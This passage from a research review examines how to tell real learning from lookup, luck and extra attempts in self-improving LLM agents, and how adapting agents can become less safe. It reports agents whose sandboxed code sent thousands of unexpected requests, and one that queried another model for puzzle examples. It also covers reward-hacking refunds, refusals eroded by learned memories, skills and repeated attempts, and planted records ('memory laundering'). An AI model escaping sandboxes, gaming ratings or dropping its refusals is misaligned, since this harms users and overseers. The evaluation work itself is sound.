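Suppose 20 of the company's 40 questions repeat earlier ones, and the other 20 are new but depend on the same facts about the database:

| Questions | Correct without notes | Correct with notes | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 8 |
| New | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 3 |
| All | 20 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 11 |

Stored totals can't answer new questions, so the three extra answers on new questions must come from facts or methods. If facts and methods help equally with repeated questions, they explain three of the eight extra answers on those, and stored totals explain the other five. That would mean about six of the 11 extra answers come from skill and five from lookup.

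The company can check this by deleting the old totals and keeping the facts. The agent should then get about 13 right in each group, or 26 in all. If it still gets 31, it wasn't relying on the totals. If no questions repeat next month, the company should expect 65% correct (13 of 20), not 78% (31 of 40). With only 20 questions in each group, chance could easily change these figures.

### Six tests

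| What the researchers change | Expected result from lookup | Expected result from skill |
|---|---|---|
| Remove near-duplicates of the test question from memory | The gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Keep the rules in memory but delete the answers | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
| Change names, numbers and wording | The agent finds no record or repeats the old answer | It works out the new answer |
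| Replace the memory with one from another task | The gain disappears | A general habit still helps, but facts about this database don't |
| Change the rule partway through the stream | The agent keeps giving outdated answers | Its score drops, then recovers as it finds the new rule |
| Erase the memory after a weight update | The gain disappears if the answers were in memory | The gain remains if the skill is in the weights |

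Each test leaves some room for doubt. After a weight update, the model may have memorised answers, so researchers also need to ask new questions. Researchers who remove near-duplicates must decide how similar is too similar, and a strict limit may remove the only record of a useful rule. If swapping in another task's notes helps as much as using the right ones, the agent may be working more carefully just because its context contains advice.

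*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) shows that lookup can fail almost completely on new combinations. The researchers used 1,500 rules for cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change step by step according to a rule. They trained a model on each rule at only one horizon, then tested it on 4,500 unseen combinations of rule and horizon. A memory with an independent entry for each combination scored nearly zero. A memory that built its entries from shared parts could transfer what it had learned to the new combinations.

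*ArcMemo* (2025) applied a similar idea to ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. It stored separate abstract concepts instead of whole solutions, which tend to combine several ideas in a way that suits only one puzzle. The score rose modestly, from 55.17 to 59.33, and stored answers would have been unlikely to produce that gain.

An agent can recover from a changed rule only if it notices the change. The database migration in CL-Bench tests whether it does. How the agent records the rule may affect whether it notices. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that writes its rules for a game as scripts. It can run a script against the recorded history, which it couldn't do with a rule written in prose, and a mismatch shows that the rule needs revision. The garden-tool agent could similarly keep a script that checks whether German prices are about a hundred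 times higher than prices for the same products elsewhere.

### Puzzles that return and puzzles never seen

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) built a task stream that separates several of these explanations. It has 25 ARC puzzles, each appearing eight times, with up to 141 other attempts in between. A program generates a new grid each time, so a stored answer won't work. The agent receives the grid and an identifier for the puzzle. It can request up to eight examples of the rule and submit up to eight wrong answers, and each example or wrong answer adds one penalty point. An unsolved puzzle gets the maximum penalty of 16.

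After 200 attempts, the researchers freeze the agent and give it two tests. One has new grids for the 25 familiar puzzles, and the other has 100 puzzles with rules that never appeared in the stream. They compare its cost with that of its stateless baseline, wiped before every puzzle:

share saved = (cost when wiped − cost with experience) / (cost when wiped)

An agent that uses six points where its wiped version uses eight has saved 25%. On the scale above, the test on familiar puzzles corresponds to a new task with the same rule, although Lenton and colleagues call it a measure of memorization. The test on unseen puzzles goes further along that scale, but the puzzle format stays the same.

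The main experiments used GLM-5.3 Flash and the weaker Qwen3.5-9B. In the simplest form of memory, the harness stored every example the agent had paid for and showed it again for free. A more advanced form, the program library, stored a program for each puzzle if the program reproduced the examples, then ran it when the puzzle returned.

| Model and what it kept | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on unseen puzzles |
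|---|---|---|
| GLM, examples only | 44% | −2% |
| GLM, its own notes (three runs) | 25% | 8% |
| GLM, told to save a program per puzzle | 74% | 7% |
| GLM, program library | 81% | 5% |
| Qwen, examples only | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen, its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen, GLM's notes and programs | 34% | −5% |
| Qwen, program library | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen, weights trained on GLM's replies | 57% | 29% |

On unseen puzzles, only the savings of 8% and 29% are clearly above zero. The program library shows how useful lookup can be when work repeats. In the second half of the stream, GLM solved 99% of the puzzles with the library, and it reached 92% of those solutions without using any examples or giving a wrong answer. But a program for one rule doesn't solve a puzzle that has a different rule.

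GLM's own notes were less useful than a plain store of examples. GLM is the agent Lorica described, whose harness often failed to show it the right rule. Lenton and colleagues compared the 40 returns on which the agent received the right rule with the 114 on which it didn't. On the 40, it solved every puzzle, and its cost was 10.6% of the maximum. On the 114, it solved 108, and its cost was 23.7% of the maximum, about the same as an agent with no memory. So the notes seem to have helped when the agent received them. The 40 weren't a random sample, however, so those puzzles may also have been easier.

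The researchers also asked GLM to keep a file of small functions that several puzzles could share, instead of storing whole solutions. The file ended up with 75 functions, but 21 of GLM's 25 programs just called a function containing the whole solution to their own puzzle. Only one function appeared in two programs. Neither this file nor a ready-made library of the functions used to build the stream's rules saved anything on unseen puzzles. GLM used the library in fewer than a tenth of its attempts, so the library result is weak evidence about what a model that used it could achieve.

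### What the trained model learned

The researchers trained Qwen by letting it play, asking GLM what it would have done in each situation Qwen met, and then updating an adapter to make GLM's replies more probable. With one user, this raised Qwen's success rate on unseen puzzles from 19.2% to 49.0%. Lorica reports that in the same experiment, the rate rose from about 18% to about 62% when two users each brought 25 different puzzles to a shared model.

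Part of this rise came from learning to use the harness. In a simple loop with no harness or tools, untrained Qwen solved about 31% of the unseen puzzles. With the harness, it gave up on about two-thirds of the test puzzles, nearly always after repeated replies that contained no readable action. So about 12 of the 30 points gained with one user only brought Qwen back to the 31% it solved without the harness.

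Better tactics explain some of the rest. Untrained Qwen answered 35% of the puzzles before seeing any example, which the trained model never did. GLM had a page of playing rules when it wrote its replies. Untrained Qwen solved 22 to 33 of the 100 puzzles per test when given the same page. The trained model solved 47 to 52, so it had learned more than the page contained.

With all 71 files GLM had stored in its context as text, about 89,000 tokens, Qwen saved 64% on familiar puzzles, slightly more than with training. It saved only 2% on unseen puzzles, which could be chance. This suggests that the training taught Qwen something the notes and programs didn't. But the comparison is unequal, because the training data contained over 21 million tokens of GLM's replies, including its reasoning. The training also cost about $1,250, not counting the cost of running Qwen itself.

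Qwen also learned the skill from a stronger teacher, GLM, which could already solve more than 90% of the unseen puzzles. Its improvement therefore doesn't show that an agent can learn the same skill from its own successes and failures. Lenton and colleagues tried two ways to train Qwen without imitating GLM's full replies. The first used only the results of Qwen's games, and progress stalled after a few early wins. In the second, Qwen often treated GLM's suggested move as one it had already made, and it played worse than before the training.

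### Practising on easier games

The *S3Gym* benchmark (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests learning from an agent's own play in seven text-based games, including chess puzzles, Minesweeper and Tetris. The agent practises on one version of a game and is tested on another, usually stricter version with new starting positions. In Snake, for instance, hitting a wall has no effect during practice but ends the game in the test. The agent doesn't see its true scores while practising, so it has to judge its own moves. The test games don't enter its memory or its training data.

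This test combines new tasks with a change in the rules. An agent that memorised moves during practice would gain little, and one that learned that walls are harmless could do worse than before it practised.

Training Qwen3-8B on its own practice games improved its play in some games and worsened it in another. In Trust Evolution, a game of repeated cooperation and cheating, its score rose from 0 to as high as 30 and was higher than the original model's in 18 of 19 later tests. In a version of Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 and stayed there in every later test. Its gains in Chess and Snake were small or temporary, and it made none in the other three games. Shi and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the drop, including wrong judgments about which moves were good and differences between the practice and test versions of the game.

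Other models kept their weights fixed and used either the full history of practice games or a summary of it. Summaries worked better in 25 of 49 pairings of model and game, the full history worked better in 21, and the two tied in three. General advice could carry over in Tetris, where o3-mini used a summary with advice to check the next block and avoid leaving holes. In Plants vs. Zombies, GPT-5.5's summary included sensible priorities but left out the details of timing and position, and the model's score fell from 38.67 to 32.33.

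How accurately an agent judged its moves also did little to predict how much its next test score rose (the correlation was −0.01). An agent can therefore correctly judge that a move worked without learning when to make it again. But each test used only three games, so the score changes are noisy and would hide a weak relationship. One of the paper's main measures also adds up only the periods when the score is above its starting value, so an agent whose score just fluctuates can appear to improve.

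### Looking at the whole attempt

How an agent reached its answer can help tell lookup from skill, but final scores leave this out. If the garden-tool agent reports the March total without running a query, it has probably copied it. If it answers a new question with one correct query that divides by a hundred, it has probably used the rule. Lenton and colleagues similarly counted how often an agent's first answer to a returning puzzle was correct without needing an example. GPT-6 Luna never managed this when its harness wiped its memory, but with a program library it did so on 72% to 86% of returns.

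*TIDE* (2026) offers three measures for analysing attempts step by step. Let P_t be the share of tasks that an agent has solved by step t, out of a maximum of T steps. The first measure, called the area under variation, averages this share over the whole period:

AUV = (1/T) · Σ (P_t + P_{t+1})/2, for t from 0 to T − 1

An agent that solves tasks early gets a higher AUV than one that solves the same tasks late. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 both solved 80.7% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, but Gemini's AUV was 62.9% and DeepSeek's was 59.0%.

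The loop ratio is the share of actions that repeat a cycle which has just led the agent back to the same situation. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, the loop ratio was 32% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and zero for DeepSeek-V3.2. The memory index is the AUV when the context contains the full record of the attempt, minus the AUV when it contains only the task and the latest observation. It was negative for several models in FrozenLake, so having their own earlier steps in the context made them slower or less successful.

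These measures track improvement within a single task, and a high AUV can come from skill the model had before it started. Researchers could test for transfer by comparing the measures on new tasks with and without experience from earlier ones. A higher AUV with fewer loops would suggest that the agent had learned to recover from mistakes, while finishing at the first step would suggest that it had stored the solution.

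### When the answers have leaked

A task isn't new to an agent if the model saw its answer in training or the agent can find it online. Such leakage makes a model look more skilled than it is, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent appear to improve after deployment, because a model that memorised the answers in training can use them with or without the records the agent saved later. Leakage may even hide learning by leaving little room to improve. It can inflate a measured improvement if the agent finds a published answer during one task and stores it for the next, or if a stored note helps the model identify which published problem it is facing.

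The ARC puzzles and the programs that generate the familiar puzzles are public, so a developer could train on them. Lenton and colleagues therefore check outside submissions on 50 private rules, half for the stream and half for the test on unseen puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote the candidate rules, and no person has tried solving them. The rules are new, but they may suit a language model better than puzzles written by people would.

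Blocking the web also takes care. The researchers ran each agent in a sandbox whose only outside connection went to the service that supplied its model. That connection was too permissive, and code the agents wrote sent 5,302 unexpected requests through it. The service rejected nearly all of them, but in one game an agent reached a different model and requested the puzzle's examples from it. The agent gained nothing, because that model couldn't have had access to the examples. The researchers have since fixed the flaw.

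Researchers can also leak the test by using it to choose a method. Lenton and colleagues chose settings for training Qwen by scoring the candidates on 100 puzzles, 23 of which were also in the test on unseen puzzles. Excluding those 23 lowered the trained model's saving only from 29% to 27%, so the overlap explains little of its improvement.

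## Telling improvement from luck and from extra attempts

Testing an agent on new questions rules out stored answers as the reason for a higher score, but the score can still rise because the agent had more attempts or got lucky. If the garden-tool agent answers a question correctly 40% of the time, its chance of being right at least once in three independent attempts is 78%, by the coverage formula. Its score would therefore be 38 points higher after three attempts than after one, even though the agent had learned nothing.

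### The retry control

An agent that writes notes after each failure and then tries again has two advantages, the notes and the extra attempt. A retry control separates their effects by giving the same agent the same number of attempts without letting it learn in between.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, ran this control on 87 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Their system, Recuris, had up to four attempts at each task and stopped once a hidden program accepted its work. After each failure, a second agent read the transcript and wrote advice into the memory. This agent was told that the attempt had failed but wasn't shown the tests or the expected output. In the control, the memory stayed as it was at the start. Both versions shared the same first attempt, so luck on that attempt couldn't cause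 a difference between their results.

| Version | Attempts allowed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, without Recuris | 1 | 30 of 87 (34.5%) |
| Starting memory | 1 | 28 of 87 (32.2%) |
| Starting memory, frozen | 4 | 51 of 87 (58.6%) |
| Updated memory | 4 | 53 of 87 (60.9%) |

The version that updated its memory gained 26 points over the standard agent, but the version with frozen memory gained 24. Their shared first attempt failed on 59 tasks. Retrying alone solved 23 of these, and retrying with new advice solved 25. Seven tasks were solved only with memory updates and five only without them. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 77% of the time.

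Counting tasks solved within four attempts can also hide learning, because a task counts the same whether the agent solves it on the fourth attempt or, with the help of advice, on the second. Yu and colleagues therefore ran four full attempts per task with each memory and measured the success rate per attempt. On the 56 tasks for which the memory contained a learned skill, the rate rose from 17.4% to 21.9%, with a 95% interval for the gain from −0.9 to 9.8 points, so the advice may have helped a little. On one task they studied more closely, the agent succeeded in 7 of 16 attempts with the starting memory and 15 of 16 with the updated one. Learning can evidently make a large difference to a single task, but we can't tell from one task how often it does.

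Agents can keep failing a task even when they are allowed to retry it. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a test built from long sequences of related tasks, two models eventually passed only 25% and 28% of the tasks they had to retry. In some transcripts, the agent repeated a mistake because it never tested its work under the conditions in which the work had to run.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, also found that repeated attempts make success more likely even when an agent's memory stays the same. They therefore propose that future tests of self-improving agents use direct retries as a baseline, with comparable budgets, feedback and success criteria.

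### RetroAgent's three attempts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning. During training, the model wrote a lesson after each attempt and could retrieve old lessons for later tasks. The training also rewarded partial progress. One test was WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. These are the shares of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts:

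| Version | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO training alone | 66.9% | 87.8% | 97.1% |
| RetroAgent, lessons switched off | 77.1% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| RetroAgent with lessons | 82.3% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

Extra attempts alone could explain the rise from 82.3% to 99.0%, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe as rapid adaptation during the test. If every task had an 82.3% chance of success on each independent attempt, three attempts would solve 99.4% of them (1 − 0.177³) without any learning. That figure would be lower if some tasks were harder than others, so the result doesn't rule out learning between attempts.

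Another sign of learning is a rising success rate on the tasks that are still unsolved. Without learning, this rate should fall or at best stay level from one attempt to the next, because the easier tasks drop out first. RetroAgent's rate rose from about 60% on its second attempt to 86% on its third. The stored lessons don't explain the rise, because the rate also rose with the lessons switched off (from 64% to 88%) and with GRPO alone (from 63% to 76%). The model may have used its earlier attempts in some other way, or the rise may be chance, since only 7% of the tasks were left for RetroAgent's third attempt.

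Without the lessons, success on the first attempt fell by 5.2 percentage points, but success within three attempts stayed at 99%. The lessons came from training tasks, so this comparison tests the value of earlier experience. It can't show whether the agent learned from its first failure at a test task. A retry control could show this by comparing attempts that can use the previous failure with attempts that start afresh.

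The first column gives better evidence for RetroAgent. Even without its lessons, the model trained with RetroAgent scored ten points higher on its first attempt than the model trained with GRPO alone. Extra attempts can't have produced that difference, so the new training method probably improved the model before the test began.

### How large a difference chance can make

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample of all the tasks an agent might meet. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For a success rate p on n tasks, with one run each, it is:

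SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 tasks and a success rate of 50%, this is 7.1 points. The error of a difference between two independent runs is larger, because both scores vary:

√(7.1² + 7.1²) = 10 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. If the garden-tool agent scored 15 points higher with its notes than without them, the interval for the true effect would run from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 35.

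The error has two sources. The company may have picked unusually easy or hard questions, and the agent may have been lucky or unlucky on the ones it got. With K runs of each task, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is:

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Here x is a task's true chance of success, Var(x) measures how much that chance differs between tasks, and E[σ²] is the average variance from one run to the next on the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the second term.

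Pairing reduces the noise from differences in question difficulty. The company runs both versions of the agent on the same questions, subtracts one version's score from the other's on each question, and calculates the standard error from those differences. A question about an obscure column is hard for both versions, so its difficulty mostly cancels out.

Suppose the 50 tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, and the chances of success with and without notes have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the gain, in points, is then:

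| Runs of each task | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

Pairing helps little with one run per task, because most of the noise comes from variation between runs of the same task. More runs reduce that noise, but without pairing they soon stop helping, because the differences between tasks remain.

Eight runs of the same 50 tasks also don't provide 400 independent results. Treating them as if they did would give a standard error of 2.5 points for one version's score, instead of the correct 4.6. Related questions cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The analyst's questions about the same table are related too, so the company should treat them as a group. Such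 mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Messing (2026), which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Developers sometimes try to remove the noise by setting the model's temperature to zero, so it always picks the most probable next token. Miller advises against this because it can change the agent's behaviour, for example by turning a question it gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right. It also doesn't reliably remove the noise, since two of Yu and colleagues' runs at temperature zero with the same memory still differed by 5.7 points on Terminal-Bench.

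A simple check is to run the same agent more than once and compare the results. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for analysing test results, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. When Yu and colleagues repeated a test of 86 customer-service tasks, with four attempts per task and nothing changed, the average difference was zero, but the 95% interval ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points. A five-point gain on a test of that size is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

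### Why task order needs its own repetitions

In a task stream, whether the agent happens to check the price units once may determine whether it gets ten answers right or wrong. The results of the 40 questions therefore depend on each other, and running them once in one order shows only one way the agent's experience can develop.

Mirtaheri and colleagues used five random orders for this reason. Suppose the company does the same and the gains are 12, 3, 9, −2 and 8 points. The average is 6 points, but if the company had tried only the first order, it would have reported a gain of 12. The standard deviation is 5.5, so the standard error is 5.5/√5 = 2.5 points. With only five values, a 95% interval is wider than usual, about 2.8 standard errors each way, and runs from −1 to 13 points.

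Each repetition has to start with the same memory and go through the whole stream of tasks. The stateless baseline also needs repeated runs, but the order of its tasks doesn't matter because the harness erases everything between them. Running the same questions in five orders doesn't measure how the agent would do on others, so the company also needs to test enough different questions.

### The best of twenty variants

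A search over harnesses tests many versions and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the company tests 20 equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. On average, the winner's score will be about 9 points too high, because the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With 80 versions, it would be about 12 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, the winner is probably better than average, but its score still tends to be too high.

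The remedy is to test the chosen version on fresh tasks. In their customer-service experiments, Yu and colleagues used 16 tasks to find failures and write changes, 12 to accept or reject the changes, and 86 for the final test. Twelve tasks were too few, even with four attempts each. A small selection set can make bad versions look good, and it can also lead the search to reject good ones. One version gained 6.2 points on the 12 tasks, with an interval from −8.3 to +22.9, and the search rejected it. That version gained 11.9 points on the 86 fresh tasks.

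Choosing from the final results would bring the bias back. Over three searches, Yu and colleagues tested nine versions on the 86 tasks and found gains of 3.8 to 17.4 points, with an average of 10.6. Reporting only the 17.4 would have turned the final test into another selection test. The average is a safer guide to what such a search achieves, and is still a substantial improvement on new tasks. Similarly, the company needs new questions for the next test once a result leads it to change its agent.

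### Success in any attempt or in every attempt

Researchers often report pass@k, also called coverage, which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For one task with success rate p and independent attempts, pass^k is p^k.

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on both. Suppose one agent always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, while a second has a 60% chance on every task:

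| Agent | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same 60% every time | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 97% | 13% |

The second agent is more useful to a programmer with a good set of tests, who can keep the one attempt that passes. The analyst at the garden-tool company usually gets one answer and can't easily check it, so the single-attempt rate matters most to her. If she needs the same report every week and a wrong one would be costly, she should care about pass^k.

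Extra attempts raise pass@k even for an agent that learns nothing, whereas pass^k can only fall or stay level as k increases. Learning that makes an agent more reliable may therefore raise pass^k a lot but pass@k very little. For example, Recuris went from 7 successes in 16 attempts to 15 on one task. At those success rates, the chance of at least one success in four attempts (pass@4) would rise from 90% to nearly 100%, while the chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4) would rise from 4% to 77%.

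Reliability also varies by chance. When Yu and colleagues reran an agent with its memory unchanged, it failed at least once on 26% of the development tasks that it had previously solved in every attempt. A company that saw these failures after an update might wrongly blame the update.

### What counts as an equal budget

A fair control needs the same resources as the agent that learns, but researchers can measure resources in several ways:

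| Matched by | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Attempts | The length of each attempt, and the work done between attempts to write notes |
| Tokens | The price per token, if a more expensive model writes the notes |
| Money | The amount of computation, because prices and discounts change |
| Time | The number of attempts, because some can run in parallel |

Comparing plain retries with an agent that learns from each failure over the same elapsed time favours the retries. The company can run four independent attempts at once, but the learning agent has to make its attempts one after another.

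Yu and colleagues gave Recuris and its control the same number of attempts on Terminal-Bench. The second agent, which read transcripts and wrote advice, used extra computation that the attempt count doesn't include, and the paper gives no token totals for the test. The control might have closed the two-task gap if it had spent the same computation on a fifth or sixth attempt.

The same money could also pay for more steps within an attempt. On WebArena, Song, Wu and colleagues gave an agent without memory up to 50 steps per attempt and agents with memory up to 30. With all four models they tested, the extra steps raised the overall score more than Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank did. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the score rose from 33.8% to 36.4% with extra steps and to 34.6% with ReasoningBank. Their own system, Hippo, reached 42.5%, so memory can still help more than a higher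 step limit. These scores are averages per attempt, so retries can't inflate them, although Hippo does make several attempts at a task to build its memory.

The notes might also change the agent's behaviour simply by adding tokens, whatever their content. Song, Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and others (2026) in which replacing condensed experience with meaningless symbols did not consistently lower task success. Comparing the agent with a version that has filler text in place of the notes would test whether their content matters.

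A method that uses more tokens per attempt can still use fewer per success. On the customer-service tasks, Recuris used 84,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 67,000 for the standard agent. But it succeeded much more often, so it used 101,000 tokens per success, compared with 116,000. These figures exclude the tokens used to build the memory, which involved failed attempts, rewriting and tests.

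Suppose building the garden-tool agent's memory costs as much as 400 attempts. In a test of 100 questions, spending the same amount on the control would give it four extra attempts at each question. In a test of 10,000 questions, it would get only one extra attempt for every 25 questions. The memory might be worth the money for a company that will use it for years but not for a short project, so researchers should report the cost of building it separately from the cost of each later task.

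Some recent papers account for extra computation more carefully. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) counts the tokens used both to build a memory and to use it. Its agent builds the memory from 200 household tasks and 400 shopping tasks. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compares its method with an agent that revises its answers, and allows that agent one revision for each chance the method has to propose a new rule. It also reports results under a controlled budget separately from results under each method's normal usage.

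### A minimum experiment

To find out whether earlier work helps its agent, the garden-tool company could do the following:

1. Choose the version to test and the main measure in advance. For the analyst, this would be the share of questions that the agent answers correctly on its first attempt.
2. Set aside 100 questions that nobody used to develop the agent.
3. Run the learning agent through all of them in five random orders, starting with the same memory each time, and score each answer before the agent gets any feedback.
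4. Run the stateless baseline five times on the same questions.
5. Run a retry control on them five times. This is the baseline with as many extra attempts as the full cost of the memory would buy. It should choose its answer in a way that the company could use in practice, such as a vote, and not by consulting the correct answers.
6. Subtract the average score of each control from that of the learning agent, question by question. Calculate the standard error from the differences, keeping questions about the same table together, and list the gain for each order.
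7. Compare the baseline's runs with each other to see how large a difference arises when nothing has changed.
8. Report how often each version was right at least once in five runs and in all five, along with the costs of building and using the memory.

If the agent learns between attempts at the same question, the company should instead do as Yu and colleagues did: start from the same first attempt, then compare later attempts made with frozen memory to those made with updated memory.

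The learning agent and the baseline together need 1,000 attempts, and the retry control adds at least 500 more. If the questions vary in difficulty as much as the tasks in the 50-task example, the standard error of the gain over the baseline would be about 3 points, plus any error added by the order of the questions and the links between them. The company would probably detect a true gain of 10 points but could easily miss one of 3 points. Detecting the smaller gain as reliably would take about 11 times as many questions.

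## How an adapting agent's behaviour can worsen after it has been tested

Suppose the garden-tool company runs this experiment and finds that its agent does answer more questions correctly than before. Before release, the company also checked that the agent wouldn't give out customers' addresses or cancel orders without asking. At the time, the agent had its original weights and an empty memory. Ten weeks later it has a full memory, and perhaps new weights, and nobody has repeated those checks.

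The agent's conduct can get worse without anyone intending it. Suppose the company also lets the agent answer customers' complaints. The agent gives one customer an undeserved refund, gets a top rating, and notes that refunds please customers. Each further refund earns another good rating, which seems to confirm the note. This resembles exploiting a scorer during a search, except that the shortcut stays in memory and affects later customers.

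### Four places where an agent can go wrong

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call it misevolution when an agent's behaviour worsens as it adapts. They looked for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer).

To study weight updates, the researchers tested models that had trained on tasks the models invented themselves, such as coding problems. The models became less safe, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In two models tested every ten training steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. An agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training, but did neither afterwards.

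Researchers tested memory in two ways. In the first, a coding agent worked through real software issues for three rounds and stored strategies, and then received requests for harmful code. In the second, the researchers wrote past experiences by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. In one case, the agent told a user with a gunshot wound to stay calm and breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good feedback before.

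For workflow, a search program improved an agent's score on ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow made three attempts at each problem and had a model combine them into one answer. The researchers then gave this agent requests for harmful code too. They also tried a simple remedy in each case, such as telling the model to treat memories as references and not as rules:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
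|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, from software issues | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, from software issues | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory, written by hand | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow's refusal rate may have fallen simply because it makes three attempts at each request. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of refusal, all three would refuse only about 5% of the time (0.363³), close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The attempts aren't really independent, because a model tends to refuse the same requests each time. The researchers also found that the last step favoured detailed answers over harmless ones. But extra attempts still help an agent get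 past its own refusals, just as they help it get past its mistakes.

To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents two similar tasks and designed the second so that careless code would cause a security problem. An agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the saved tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The researchers didn't test agents that started the second task without a saved tool, so the figure may mostly reflect how often these models write insecure code. Reuse still matters because it repeats a flaw in every later task that uses the tool.

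### Do harmless lessons really make agents less safe?

Two studies from 2026 tested this with other agents. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up memories from harmless tasks only, using Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. With Agent Workflow Memory, the share of harmful requests that the agents carried out rose by 2 to 14 percentage points in all 21 combinations of model and test. Some of the individual rises could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise in all 21.

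The memories also made the context longer, which might have distracted the models from their safety instructions. To check this, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On a test of harmful web requests, five models carried out 41% of the requests with no memories, 53% with ReasoningBank memories and 43% with the extra instructions. So the content of the memories caused most of the rise. The researchers think records of completed tasks encourage an agent to act, and contain few examples of when not to.

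Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, found similar results with five other models and written skills, such as how to publish a page or complete a purchase. On average, skills raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 points, and raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action by the same amount. In one example, an agent without skills refused to heat a phone in a microwave. With a general skill for handling objects, it recognised the danger but still switched the microwave on.

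Part of the effect arises because a more capable agent is also more capable of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that in some cases that had turned from safe to unsafe, the memory had only helped the agent produce a correctly formatted command. But greater capability can't explain everything. Zhang and colleagues compared one model's attempts at the same harmful requests with and without skills. Of the 151 attempts that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of the 165 unsafe attempts became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent still failed to complete the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed harm would have missed them.

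The skills had this effect only when they fitted the request. The rate of unsafe actions averaged 43% without skills, 43% with skills picked at random and 53% with matching skills. Revising the skills for 100 rounds based on harmless tasks improved agents' performance on those tasks by a further 9.6 points, but it also raised their rate of unsafe actions by another 4.9 points.

### Lessons and data in the wrong place

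Most people who use the garden-tool agent will never ask it for anything harmful, but it could still harm them by applying a sound lesson where it doesn't belong. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simulated personal assistant and the emails, calendar, finances and health records of a fictional user. The assistant first did ordinary tasks and could revise its memory, standing instructions or tools. It and a copy that hadn't learned anything then did the same new tasks, which could be completed safely.

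The learning assistant failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the copy failed none, but the researchers had searched for tests on which only the learning assistant failed. Across all the versions of the tests they tried during the search, the learning assistant failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the copy failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, although these versions also came from a search for failures. Another limitation is that language models judged the results.

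Changes to tools led to failures most often in the selected tests (56%), followed by changes to standing instructions (39%) and memory (37%). One new tool hid private details only if the agent asked it to, when the safe choice was to hide them by default. Rules containing words like "always" sometimes overrode the original safety instructions. Memories often lost the context in which they applied, so a detail the assistant had properly used for a medical appointment could appear in a message to an employer.

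Privacy is harder to protect when several people share an agent. If the garden-tool agent serves two competing shops, it could use a note about one shop's 20% discount to prepare an offer for the other. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical case in which a research group's shared playbook reveals one member's unpublished work. The agent saves the information because it is useful, but has no way to mark it as private.

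### Records planted by an outsider

An outsider can also cause such a change on purpose. An agent that reads emails, web pages or customers' messages may store false information planted in them and act on it weeks later, in a conversation that looks normal. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for cases where an agent summarises contaminated text and later reuses the summary. A filter that looks for suspicious wording may not flag the summary.

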